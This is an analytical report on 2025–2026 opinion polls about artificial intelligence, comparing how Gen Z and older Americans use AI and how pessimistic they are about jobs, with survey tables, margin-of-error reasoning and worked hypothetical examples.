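Most of the September results are about safety and trust. Among adults, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that people considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation by 81% to 14%. The headline refers to the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure doesn't show a fall in concern from March's 80%, because the March question didn't specify a danger. It also doesn't show a rise from the 54% of May 2023, when respondents chose between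 AI as a danger and AI as a benefit instead of rating their concern.

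## Whether using AI goes with pessimism about it

In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, Gen Z was the generation most likely to have used AI and the most pessimistic about the job market. Only 16% of Gen Z adults said they had never used AI tools, compared with 27% of all adults. But when surveys compare individuals instead of generations, frequent users are usually more hopeful about AI than other people and about as likely to expect harm to jobs, so Gen Z's pessimism may not come from using AI.

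### Who uses AI, and where

| Generation | Feel they know at least a good amount about AI | Have used AI for research | Have used AI for school or work projects | Have never used AI | Workers using AI in their job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 64% | 63% | 42% | 16% | 21% |
| Millennials | 52% | 52% | 35% | 21% | 37% |
| Gen X | 47% | 57% | 27% | 22% | 39% |
| Baby Boomers | 29% | 41% | 10% | 39% | 28% |
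| Silent Generation | 11% | 18% | 1% | 54% | not published |
| All | 45% | 51% | 27% | 27% | 32% |

Gen Z doesn't lead in every use of AI. Gen X was as likely to have had AI write something (35% in both generations) and slightly more likely to have used it for medical advice (26% compared with 23%).

These figures show whether people had ever used AI, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. Quinnipiac last asked about frequency in April 2025, when 26% of Gen Z used AI tools very often, compared with 19% of Millennials and 16% of Gen X. The shares who used them either very often or sometimes were almost equal, at 48%, 46% and 49% respectively.

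More recent surveys suggest that people in their thirties and forties are the heaviest users. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 31% of adults aged 18 to 29 used chatbots daily, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49, in a February survey of 5,119 adults.

Quinnipiac found that only 21% of Gen Z workers were using AI to help them do their job. The figure for older workers must have been about 34%. If the poll reached 120 Gen Z workers, that 13-point gap is only just outside its margin of error of about ±10 points. The kind of work people do probably explains some of the gap, because 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their job but only 18% of blue-collar workers did, and many people in their early twenties work in shops, restaurants and warehouses.

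Pew's results don't show the same gap. Among employed adults, 41% of those aged 18 to 29 used chatbots for tasks at work, about the same as the 43% of those aged 30 to 49. Pew counted anyone who had ever used them this way, while Quinnipiac asked about using AI now, so young workers may use it less regularly. Quinnipiac's figure may also be low by chance. In its April 2025 poll, 27% of Gen Z workers used AI for their work very often or sometimes, the same share as workers overall.

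### Comparing generations and comparing people

Quinnipiac's Tamilla Triantoro said in the March 2026 release that younger Americans knew AI tools best but were the most pessimistic about jobs. "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions," she said. This is true when the five generations are compared with one another. The more a generation felt it knew about AI, the more likely its members were to expect fewer job opportunities, without exception.

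Income groups in the same poll don't fit the pattern. People in households with incomes above $200,000 were the least pessimistic income group about the job market, even though 61% of them felt they knew at least a good amount about AI and only 7% had never used it.

In the April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, people who used AI more often were more optimistic about it. Among those who used it very often, 74% expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 50% of those who used it sometimes, 28% of those who used it rarely and 20% of those who never used it. On education, the share expecting more good than harm was 59% among the most frequent users and 18% among non-users. A comparison of generations can't show whether the pessimistic people within a generation are the ones who use AI. Inferring that from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and here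 it would give the wrong answer, at least for views of AI in general.

A hypothetical count of how many people are hopeful about AI, out of 100 younger and 100 older people, shows how both patterns can be true at once.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 24 of 60 hopeful (40%) | 14 of 20 hopeful (70%) |
| Other people | 4 of 40 hopeful (10%) | 24 of 80 hopeful (30%) |
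| Everyone | 28 of 100 hopeful (28%) | 38 of 100 hopeful (38%) |

The younger group uses AI three times as much and is less hopeful overall, even though frequent users are more hopeful in both groups. Younger people are less hopeful at each level of use, so something other than use must explain the difference, perhaps that they are looking for their first jobs. Their heavy use makes the group look more hopeful than it otherwise would. If only 20 of the 100 younger people were frequent users, as in the older group, just 16 would be hopeful.

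In April 2025, Gen Z adults used AI more than adults overall and were more optimistic about it. 47% of them expected it to do more good than harm in daily life, compared with 38% of all adults. If Gen Z adults at each level of use had answered like all adults at that level, 43% would have expected more good than harm. By March 2026, Gen Z's actual figure had fallen to 36%. The same calculation isn't possible for that year because Quinnipiac didn't publish results by frequency of use.

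Pew's survey is closer to the invented example. Adults under 30 were about as likely to use chatbots daily as those aged 30 to 49, but 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the older group. Since the two groups had nearly the same level of use, most of that 9-point difference must come from something other than use.

Except for young adults, groups in that survey that used AI more were also more optimistic about it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Men were more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% compared with 20%) and to expect AI to benefit them personally (29% compared with 17%). Upper-income adults used chatbots more than lower-income adults and were twice as likely to expect a personal benefit. Asian adults used them most, at 70%, and were the only racial or ethnic group in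 which more people expected AI to be good for them than bad.

### People who feel they know a lot about AI

In March 2026, Quinnipiac broke down several answers by how much people felt they knew about AI, which is the closest the poll comes to comparing heavy and light users.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Expect more good in daily life | Expect more harm in daily life |
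|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 44% | 40% | 54% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 40% | 53% |
| Just some | 35% | 37% | 33% | 55% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 12% | 22% | 61% |

People who felt they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, but they were also almost twice as likely as the least informed to expect more good than harm. This is partly because they were more willing to take a position. Only 5% of them gave no answer to the question about daily life, compared with 17% of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

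Hope and worry also often go together. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. A person who finds AI useful every day can still be very concerned about what governments or employers will do with it.

People who said they knew a great deal about AI became much more pessimistic between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more good than harm in daily life fell from 58% to 40%, while the share expecting more harm rose from 31% to 54%. Each poll included about 190 such people, so the 18-point fall has a margin of error of roughly ±13 points. Among people who said they knew hardly anything about AI, the share expecting more good barely changed, from 20% to 22%, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 38 points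 to 18.

The people who report a given level of knowledge about AI may differ between the two years, because respondents rate themselves and may have changed their standards as AI became more familiar. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that the strong link between use and hope in April 2025 was equally strong a year later. Quinnipiac didn't split the job-market question by use or knowledge in either poll.

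### Gallup's survey of people aged 14 to 29

Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*, published in April 2026, gives more detail on how young people's feelings vary with use. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, in partnership with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. The adults belonged to Gallup's randomly recruited panel, and 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 took part through a parent on the panel. The full report, *The AI Paradox* (2026), gives a margin of error of ±3.6 points, including the design effect.

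About half of respondents used generative AI at least weekly (22% daily and another 29% weekly), and 19% never used it. These shares had hardly changed since March 2025. School students were more likely than Gen Z adults to use it at least weekly (56% versus 48%).

Gallup also asked whether AI made people feel each of five emotions. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Feeling about AI | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
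|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | about the same as 2026 | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The differences between daily users and non-users are large. The gap in anger is 41 points, while the margin of error for each group of around 300 people is about ±8 points.

It is harder to tell what causes the link. Using AI may make people like it, but people who already dislike it may also avoid it. The second effect is probably large. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason. And not having had a good experience with AI is unlikely to be the main explanation for why 59% of Gallup's non-users were angry.

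Gallup's earlier survey, *How American Youth View AI*, covered nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28. The two surveys therefore covered the same birth years, so the drop in excitement can't come from a change in who counts as Gen Z. More frequent use can't explain it either, because frequency stayed the same.

Excitement also fell among daily users, by 18 points (from about 62% to 44%), and their hope fell by 11 points. Since overall excitement fell from 36% to 22%, excitement among people who used AI less often or not at all must have fallen from about 29% to 16%. Double-digit drops in both groups point to a shared cause.

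Anger rose 9 points overall, but among daily users it was statistically similar to the year before, so most of the rise must have come from people who used AI less often.

Young workers also became warier of AI at work. Of the employed respondents, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, and 15% thought the reverse. A year earlier, the figures were 37% and 20%. "Risks" could include mistakes or lost skills as well as lost jobs. Gallup also didn't break this result down by how often respondents used AI.

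### Frequent users and the job market

People's general feelings about AI are a poor guide to their forecasts about jobs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, shows this by reporting both separately for heavy and light users. The center surveyed 1,320 US adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. It counted people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they had used it less.

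| Share expecting a negative impact over the next ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| On employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| On employment and jobs, very negative only | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Heavy users were far less negative than non-users about AI's overall impact, but the two groups were almost equally negative about its impact on jobs. The margin of error for the difference between them on jobs is about ±10 points, so the poll could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Heavy users were less likely to expect a very negative impact on jobs (26%, compared with 41% of non-users).

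If these figures hold within each age group, differences in AI use can't explain why adults under 30 were more negative about jobs (69%) than older adults, because no mix of three groups at 57% to 59% can average 69%. Annenberg, Gallup and Quinnipiac didn't publish young adults' job forecasts by AI use, so the assumption remains untested.

AI use also had no clear connection with people's worries about their own work. In its survey of February 17 to March 20, Annenberg asked people how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Among those who were working, about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried. Only around 110 non-users had jobs, so differences this small are weak evidence of a real gap.

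### Following the same people over time

A survey taken once can't separate the effect of using AI from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. Studies that follow the same people over time can separate them better, but none of those available from 2026 focuses on Gen Z.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, about four months apart. On average, their views of AI's overall impact didn't change measurably, but individual answers did change. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Annenberg could use these interviews to check whether people who started using AI more became more pessimistic, but its report doesn't include that comparison.

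The best evidence that using AI can increase worry about jobs is *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026). It compares the views of 124 employees of North Carolina's transportation department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. Most had little or no experience with Copilot. After the trial, they rated it less useful than they had expected (3.62 on a five-point scale, down from 3.85), though they were just as willing to keep using it. Fewer had concerns about accuracy and privacy, but more had concerns about jobs and skills. Among employees whose overall view of Copilot had worsened, the share with concerns about jobs or skills rose from 5% to 48%.

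The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so news about AI during those eight weeks could have had the same effect. The category also mixes the fear of losing a job with the fear of losing skills. Some of the movement in opinion was bound to happen, because people who give extreme answers the first time tend to give more moderate ones the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. Of the 19 most enthusiastic employees, 68% became less enthusiastic, while 40% of the 35 most skeptical became more positive.

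*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a different result, based on surveying 114 people three times over more than a year. They described themselves as increasingly dependent on AI, but their positive and negative feelings about it both weakened. On a five-point scale, average agreement with positive statements fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and with negative statements from 3.45 to 3.17. If growing reliance on AI normally produced pessimism, the negative score should have risen.

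### Why Gen Z might use AI more and expect worse

One possible explanation is that people who use AI see what it can do and realize that it could replace them. The transportation employees' growing concern about jobs fits this, and so does the turn against AI among people who felt they knew a great deal about it. But Gen Z became less impressed with AI over the same period. In Gallup's survey, the share who agreed that AI tools could help them get work done faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who expected AI to help them come up with new ideas also fell. Someone who thinks a chatbot is mediocre can still expect employers to replace people with it, but that expectation would come more from what they think employers will do than from being impressed by the tool.

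Another explanation is that people resent AI because they have to use it. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, one respondent described switching search engines and email services to avoid AI features that she couldn't turn off. Change Research found complaints like this across age groups, so they are a weak explanation for why Gen Z stands out.

School could put more pressure on young people to use AI than others face, and Annenberg's surveys offer weak evidence of this. The share of adults under 30 who used AI almost every day dropped from 25% in late winter to 14% in summer, when most students are on vacation, while among those aged 30 to 49 it only fell from 28% to 23%. But students who use AI for schoolwork aren't necessarily forced to. Gallup found that 74% of school students had AI rules at their school, and that 65% of those students were allowed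 to use AI for schoolwork. Only 28% of all students said their school gave them AI tools for it. Students may still feel they have little choice if they think everyone else is using AI, and none of these surveys asked young people whether they would rather not use it. But if young people were pessimistic mainly because they resented being forced to use AI, daily users would probably be angrier than non-users, and in Gallup's survey they were much less angry.

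The best-fitting explanation is that Gen Z's use of AI and its pessimism about jobs have mostly separate causes. Young people tend to take up new technology early, and they are also at the age when people look for their first jobs. Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, told Axios for *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that worse prospects for entry-level workers may be behind the rise in anger, which was greatest among the oldest members of the generation. They are also the most likely to be looking for work or starting a career, yet the adults in Gallup's survey used AI less often than the school students did.

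## What other surveys find about young people's job fears

In other surveys, too, most young Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but they aren't always more pessimistic than older people. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 73% of adults under 30 in a June 2026 Pew survey expected fewer jobs, about the same share as among people aged 30 to 64. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey with Bentley University in which 75% of people aged 18 to 29 expected fewer jobs, compared with 79% of all adults.

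Several pollsters asked about jobs in other ways. Verasight asked respondents whether they agreed with a prediction, in *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026). Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports on a Fox News poll that asked voters whether AI helps or hurts job creation. Talev's *Youth poll* (2026) covers a survey by Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab about jobs that people believed AI had already taken. Gallup (2026) interviewed workers about their own jobs.

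The Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard Kennedy School polls only people aged 18 to 29. Its *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) covered AI, but its *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) had no question about AI and had one about finding work after college.

In the table, a dash means that no figure is given or that the poll covered only young people.

| Survey | Sample and dates | Mode | Question | Young people | All |
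|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, March 19–23, 2026 | Phone | Will AI decrease or increase job opportunities, or not make much difference? | 81% decrease (18–29) | 70% |
| Pew Research Center (2026) | 3,488 adults, June 22–28, 2026 | Mostly online, some phone | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years? | 73% fewer (18–29) | 71% |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | Adults, 2026 | – | Will AI reduce or increase the number of US jobs over the next 10 years? | 75% reduce (18–29) | 79% |
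| Verasight | 1,000 adults, May 13–18, 2026 | – | Do you agree that AI will cause widespread job losses in the next ten years? | – | 68% agree |
| Fox News (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters, April 17–20, 2026 | Phone, and online by text invitation | Does AI help or hurt US job creation? | More say hurt than help (under 30) | 56% hurt |
| Harvard IOP, fall | 2,040 people aged 18–29, November 3–7, 2025 | – | Is AI a threat to your job prospects? | 59% yes | – |
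| Harvard IOP, spring | 342 four-year college students among 2,018 people aged 18–29, March 26–April 3, 2026 | Ipsos panel | How hard will it be for your classmates to find a permanent job? | 70% difficult | – |
| Axios and Generation Lab (Talev) | 1,075 people aged 18–34, July 29–August 4, 2026 | – | Have you, or has someone you know, lost a job to AI? | 3% have, 24% know someone | – |
| Gallup, workers | 507 workers, August 3–24, 2026 | Phone | Are you worried that technology will make your job obsolete? | 34% worried (18–44) | 27% |

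### Pew's survey of June 2026

Pew Research Center asked the question closest to Quinnipiac's job-market question. It asked whether, over the next 20 years, AI would lead to more jobs in the United States, lead to fewer jobs or "not make much difference". Among all adults, 71% expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% chose "not sure".

Respondents also said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows McClain and Park's results for both questions by age.

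| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2021 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 31% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 34% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 41% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 43% | 59% | 59% |
| All | 64% | 71% | 37% | 51% | 52% |

The 12-point rise in young adults' pessimism about jobs is probably real. If Pew reached 350 people under 30 in each survey, and the design effect was 1.6 as in Quinnipiac's poll, the margin of error for the change would be about ±9 points.

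In Pew's surveys, young adults' concern about AI in general changed far more than any other age group's. In 2024 they were much less concerned than people over 50. Two years later they were slightly more concerned than adults overall, partly because concern among people aged 50 to 64 had fallen. Quinnipiac also found little difference, with 78% of Gen Z and 80% of all adults concerned. Pew's percentages are lower because it counted people who were equally concerned and excited, 37% of the total, separately.

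Pew's data also provide the support that the Quinnipiac poll couldn't give to The National's headline about "increasingly concerned" young Americans.

Pew got its 73% figure by asking respondents for a prediction, as Quinnipiac did, rather than asking how they felt. The title of Pew's article nevertheless describes young adults as "concerned" that AI will take jobs.

### Young adults became more pessimistic faster

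Quinnipiac, Pew and Gallup each asked at least twice about the number of jobs or job opportunities. The next table shows how many points more pessimistic adults under 30 were than older adults. A minus sign means the younger group was less pessimistic. The figures for older adults are estimated from the total, assuming that people under 30 make up a fifth of all adults.

| Survey | Earlier gap | Gap in 2026 |
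|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | +6 (April 2025) | +14 |
| Pew Research Center | −4 (August 2024) | +3 |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | −14 (2025) | −5 |

In all three surveys, pessimism rose 7 to 9 points more among young adults than among older ones. Quinnipiac's polls alone are weak evidence, because the margin of error for their 8-point difference was about ±12 points. Three separate surveys with nearly the same result are much better evidence. Even if the other two were as imprecise as Quinnipiac's, the margin of error for the average difference would be 12 ÷ √3, or about ±7 points, which is slightly less than the average.

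Optimism among young people also fell by similar amounts in both surveys. In Gallup's survey, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to increase the number of jobs dropped from 14% to 5% in a year. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Gen Z who expected this dropped from 15% to 4%.

### Why Quinnipiac's generation gap is wider

The surveys differ on whether young people are now more pessimistic than older adults. The gap is 14 points in Quinnipiac's poll but only 3 in Pew's. The margin of error for that 11-point difference is about ±10, under the same assumptions about Pew's sample as before, so chance could account for most of it. But the three surveys were in the same order the previous time, with young adults most pessimistic relative to older adults in Quinnipiac's poll and least in Gallup's. That makes a lasting difference in method more likely.

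Age bands aren't the reason, because Quinnipiac's Gen Z adults and Pew's youngest group were both aged 18 to 29.

The "not sure" option, which Quinnipiac's interviewers didn't offer, probably doesn't explain Pew's narrower generation gap either. When Pew asked a related question in February 2026, about AI's impact over the next 20 years, older adults were more often unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026). If some older people who would otherwise predict fewer jobs choose "not sure" instead, Pew's gap should be wider than Quinnipiac's.

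Answer options may still affect how much pessimism a poll finds. In the fall 2025 Harvard poll, 44% of young adults expected AI to reduce opportunities and 14% expected gains, according to SAN's *Americans under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions*. The other 42% gave neither answer. In Quinnipiac's poll seven months earlier, 61% of Gen Z expected fewer job opportunities and only about a quarter expected neither fewer nor more.

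The time horizon more plausibly explains the gap. Quinnipiac gave no date, so a 22-year-old could answer about next year's job search and a 60-year-old about the years until retirement. Pew asked about the next 20 years, so everyone was considering the same period. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about the next ten years and still found people under 30 more pessimistic about jobs than older adults, at 69% compared with roughly 55%.

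The time horizon doesn't seem to affect the total much. Verasight's 68% for ten years is close to Pew's 71% for twenty, even though "widespread job losses" is a stronger prediction than "fewer jobs". The format may have offset the stronger wording, since people tend to agree with statements pollsters present to them.

How the pollsters reach people could also matter. Quinnipiac relies on young people who answer calls from unknown numbers, while Pew mostly surveys members of a standing panel online. If the young people who answer are unusually gloomy about work, Quinnipiac's figure for young people would be too high in every poll, though there is no direct evidence that they are.

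The wording is probably the most important difference between the surveys. Pew and Gallup asked about the number of jobs. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", and Annenberg asked about the impact on employment, which can include how hard it is to get hired. Young adults were much more pessimistic than older people in the two surveys with the broader wording, and equally or less pessimistic in the two that asked only about the number of jobs. We would expect this if young people think AI will make it especially hard to start a career, but don't think it will destroy more jobs in total than older people do.

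The May survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) supports this explanation. Two-thirds of students thought entry-level workers were most at risk of losing job opportunities because of AI, compared with just over half of workers. However, the four surveys also differ in other ways, so the pattern across them is only suggestive.

### Workers' fears for their own jobs

Saad reported that 27% of workers in August 2026 were worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, close to the 30% in Quinnipiac's March poll, although the questions differed. In the 2023 version of its question, Gallup asked whether people were "worried or not worried" about this happening to them personally "in the near future", and it referred to technology in general. Quinnipiac asked about AI specifically, gave no time frame and offered four levels of concern. The similar results suggest that about three in ten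 workers have this fear and that the exact wording matters little.

Both pollsters also found an increase over about a year, seven points in Gallup's polling and nine in Quinnipiac's. Gallup's margin of error for workers is ±6 points in a single poll and larger for a change between two polls. Its rise could be chance if taken alone, but that is unlikely because Quinnipiac found a similar rise.

Gallup's results by age appear at first to contradict Quinnipiac's. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026) that 34% of people aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 26% of Gen Z workers were concerned, a smaller share than among workers overall.

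Gallup's younger group, however, includes most Millennials, and 34% of Millennial workers were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll. Combining Quinnipiac's Gen Z and Millennial workers gives about 31%, which is close to Gallup's 34%. The polls differ more on older workers. Quinnipiac found concern among 25% of Gen X and 35% of Baby Boomers, compared with 19% of Gallup's older group, although the Baby Boomer figure probably comes from few interviews. Gallup's 34% therefore doesn't show that workers in their twenties are especially worried. They could be less worried than people in their thirties in both polls.

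Fewer workers expect to lose their jobs. In another Gallup survey, from February 2026, about 18% thought technology was likely to eliminate their role within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (2026).

Concern is much higher when questions mention other people's jobs. AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll*, an undated report from a radio station, covers a survey about AI replacing respondents' own jobs or those of others in their community. About 66% of people aged 18 to 29 were concerned, compared with 72% of those aged 65 and over. Retired people can worry about their neighbors' jobs even though they have none of their own to lose.

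### Jobs that people believe AI has already taken

In the Axios and Generation Lab poll, 3% of people aged 18 to 34 said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI. Another 24% knew someone who had, and 61% didn't know anyone who had. Talev adds the first two groups together to get the poll's leading figure, 27%.

The 24% is a poor guide to how common these losses are, because many people can know about the same one. If 3% of young adults had lost a job to AI and each respondent knew the work histories of nine others, the chance that at least one of the nine had lost a job this way would be 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%. If the rate were 1%, each respondent would need to know the work histories of about 27 people for the same result, which is still not a large circle of friends.

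The 3% figure is more direct, but it depends on people knowing why they lost their jobs. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the reason. Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary cause in early 2026, according to Gallup (2026).

Young adults are gloomy about finding work even when pollsters don't mention AI. In the Axios poll, 35% thought it would be very difficult to find a job and 43% somewhat difficult. In the spring Harvard poll, 70% of students at four-year colleges expected their classmates to have difficulty finding a permanent job, including 22% who thought it would be very difficult. The 70% figure is based on only 342 students, so its margin of error is about ±6 points.

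That gloom may affect their forecasts about AI. In the Axios poll, 48% of young adults rated the national economy as poor. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Generation Lab, told Talev that with AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". AI seems to play a larger role in the May survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, in which two-thirds of students were pessimistic about the job market and more than half said that AI made them more pessimistic. But people don't always know what shaped their views, and a student who has sent 80 applications without a reply can't tell how many of them AI affected.

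In the Axios poll, 71% of people aged 18 to 34 also said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. That includes anyone who was equally uneasy both times, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Pew's finding of growing concern.

Surveys of expectations can't settle whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. Nobody can check Pew's 20-year forecast until 2046, and agreement among respondents isn't independent evidence if most of them have followed the same news. Young people may know more than others about hiring for junior positions because they are the ones applying, but they have no similar advantage in predicting total employment 20 years ahead. People's forecasts also don't show whether they will act on them.

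### How job loss ranks among worries about AI

Job loss ranks near the top, but not always first, when people rate several possible harms from AI. Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts in six areas. The table shows the results from Balara, which exclude people who gave no answer.

| Area | Hurts | Helps | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| US job creation | 56% | 21% | 21% |
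| The national economy | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| US competitiveness with other countries | 32% | 38% | 29% |
| Respondents' own lives | 30% | 26% | 43% |

Privacy came first and jobs second. More people under 30 said "hurts" than "helps" in all six areas, so their pessimism wasn't limited to work. Voters were far more negative about job creation than about their own lives, and Quinnipiac found a similar gap between its questions about the job market and people's own jobs.

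beSpacific's *Most Americans worry AI will permanently displace workers, poll finds* reported that in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 71% feared permanent job losses, 67% thought AI would have uncontrollable consequences, and 58% thought it could put humanity's future at risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans were also concerned about jobs but optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

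Neither Quinnipiac nor these other pollsters asked people to rank the dangers of AI, so a narrow lead for one worry means little. The closest thing to a ranking comes from a 2021 Pew survey, in which job loss was among the top reasons Americans gave for being concerned about AI, according to McClain and Park.

In Harvard's fall 2025 poll, 59% of young people saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for the outsourcing of jobs to other countries and 31% for immigration (Allwork.Space, 2025). Respondents rated each threat separately, but AI's 11-point lead over outsourcing is too large to be chance in a sample of 2,040.

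Technology has moved up slightly among workers' fears about their own jobs. In August 2023, Gallup found that 22% of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, behind the 31% who feared a cut in benefits and the 24% who feared lower wages. Three years later, Sputnik puts fear of benefit cuts at 33%, obsolescence at 27% and layoffs at 24%. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error.

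Few young adults name AI or unemployment as the country's most important problem. In the spring 2026 Harvard poll, young adults said in their own words which national issue concerned them most. 1% said jobs or unemployment, compared with 7% for inflation and 17% for war, the military or Iran. Another 10% said "the economy", and some of them may have had jobs in mind. Harvard IOP doesn't list AI separately, so any mentions of it must be within the 11% of "other" answers. The poll took place within two weeks of Quinnipiac's, so few young adults put jobs first even when most of them expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

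### Young people in Europe

Young Europeans also seem more fearful about AI and work than their elders. In a European Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026, fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated respondents (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*).

The European results match only some of the American ones, though Stan describes them as the same. If the Commission asked about people's own jobs, its age pattern is closer to Gallup's results for workers under 45 than to Quinnipiac's for Gen Z workers, who were no more concerned than others. If it asked about jobs in general, the pattern is closer to the results of Quinnipiac's job-market question than to Pew's.

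The surveys differ more clearly on education. Less-educated Europeans were more fearful, but in Quinnipiac's poll, Americans without a four-year degree were no more pessimistic than graduates about the job market or their own jobs. AI use at work probably doesn't explain this difference, because the share of workers who use AI in their jobs is similar, at about 27% in the European survey and about 32% in Quinnipiac's.

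## Why people expect fewer jobs but not the loss of their own

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. The gap was widest for Gen Z, at 55 points (81% and 26%), compared with 31 to 42 points for Millennials, Gen X and Baby Boomers. People can give both answers without contradicting themselves, although Tamilla Triantoro called a similar gap in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll the "Workforce Paradox". Gen Z's gap is probably wider mostly because many young people are looking for a job, or training for one, rather than trying to keep the one they have.

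### How both answers can be right

Quinnipiac asked all adults about the job market but only workers about their own jobs. This difference in who was asked explains almost none of the overall gap, because white-collar and blue-collar workers were both about as pessimistic about the job market as everyone else.

The gap also appears when the same people answer both questions. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports a December 2025 survey in which 10% of US workers worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3% and 65%.

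What people stand to lose matters more. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 retire or move on each year, and 150 people are trying to get into it. Employers used to replace everyone who left. Now AI does some of the work, so they hire 80 people a year instead of 100, but they don't dismiss anyone.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
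| Leave by choice | 100 | 100 |
| Dismissed | 0 | 0 |
| Hired | 100 | 80 |
| Workers at the end of the year | 1,000 | 980 |
| Job seekers' chance of being hired | 67% | 53% |

The number of jobs falls by only 2%, but a job seeker's chances fall by a fifth. All 1,150 people could correctly predict fewer job opportunities while none of the 1,000 workers had reason to fear dismissal, so the two answers could differ by 100 points without anyone being mistaken. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes research showing a similar pattern, in which employment fell among early-career workers in exposed occupations but not among their older colleagues.

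The questions also differ because respondents predicted AI's effect on the number of jobs, while workers rated their concern about losing their own. If everyone expected AI to eliminate one job in ten at random, they would all predict fewer jobs, but many workers could reasonably answer "not so concerned" because each would have a 90% chance of keeping their job.

Perceived risk also varies widely among workers. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, but about half of workers put the chance below 5%. A minority with high estimates can raise the average while most people feel safe.

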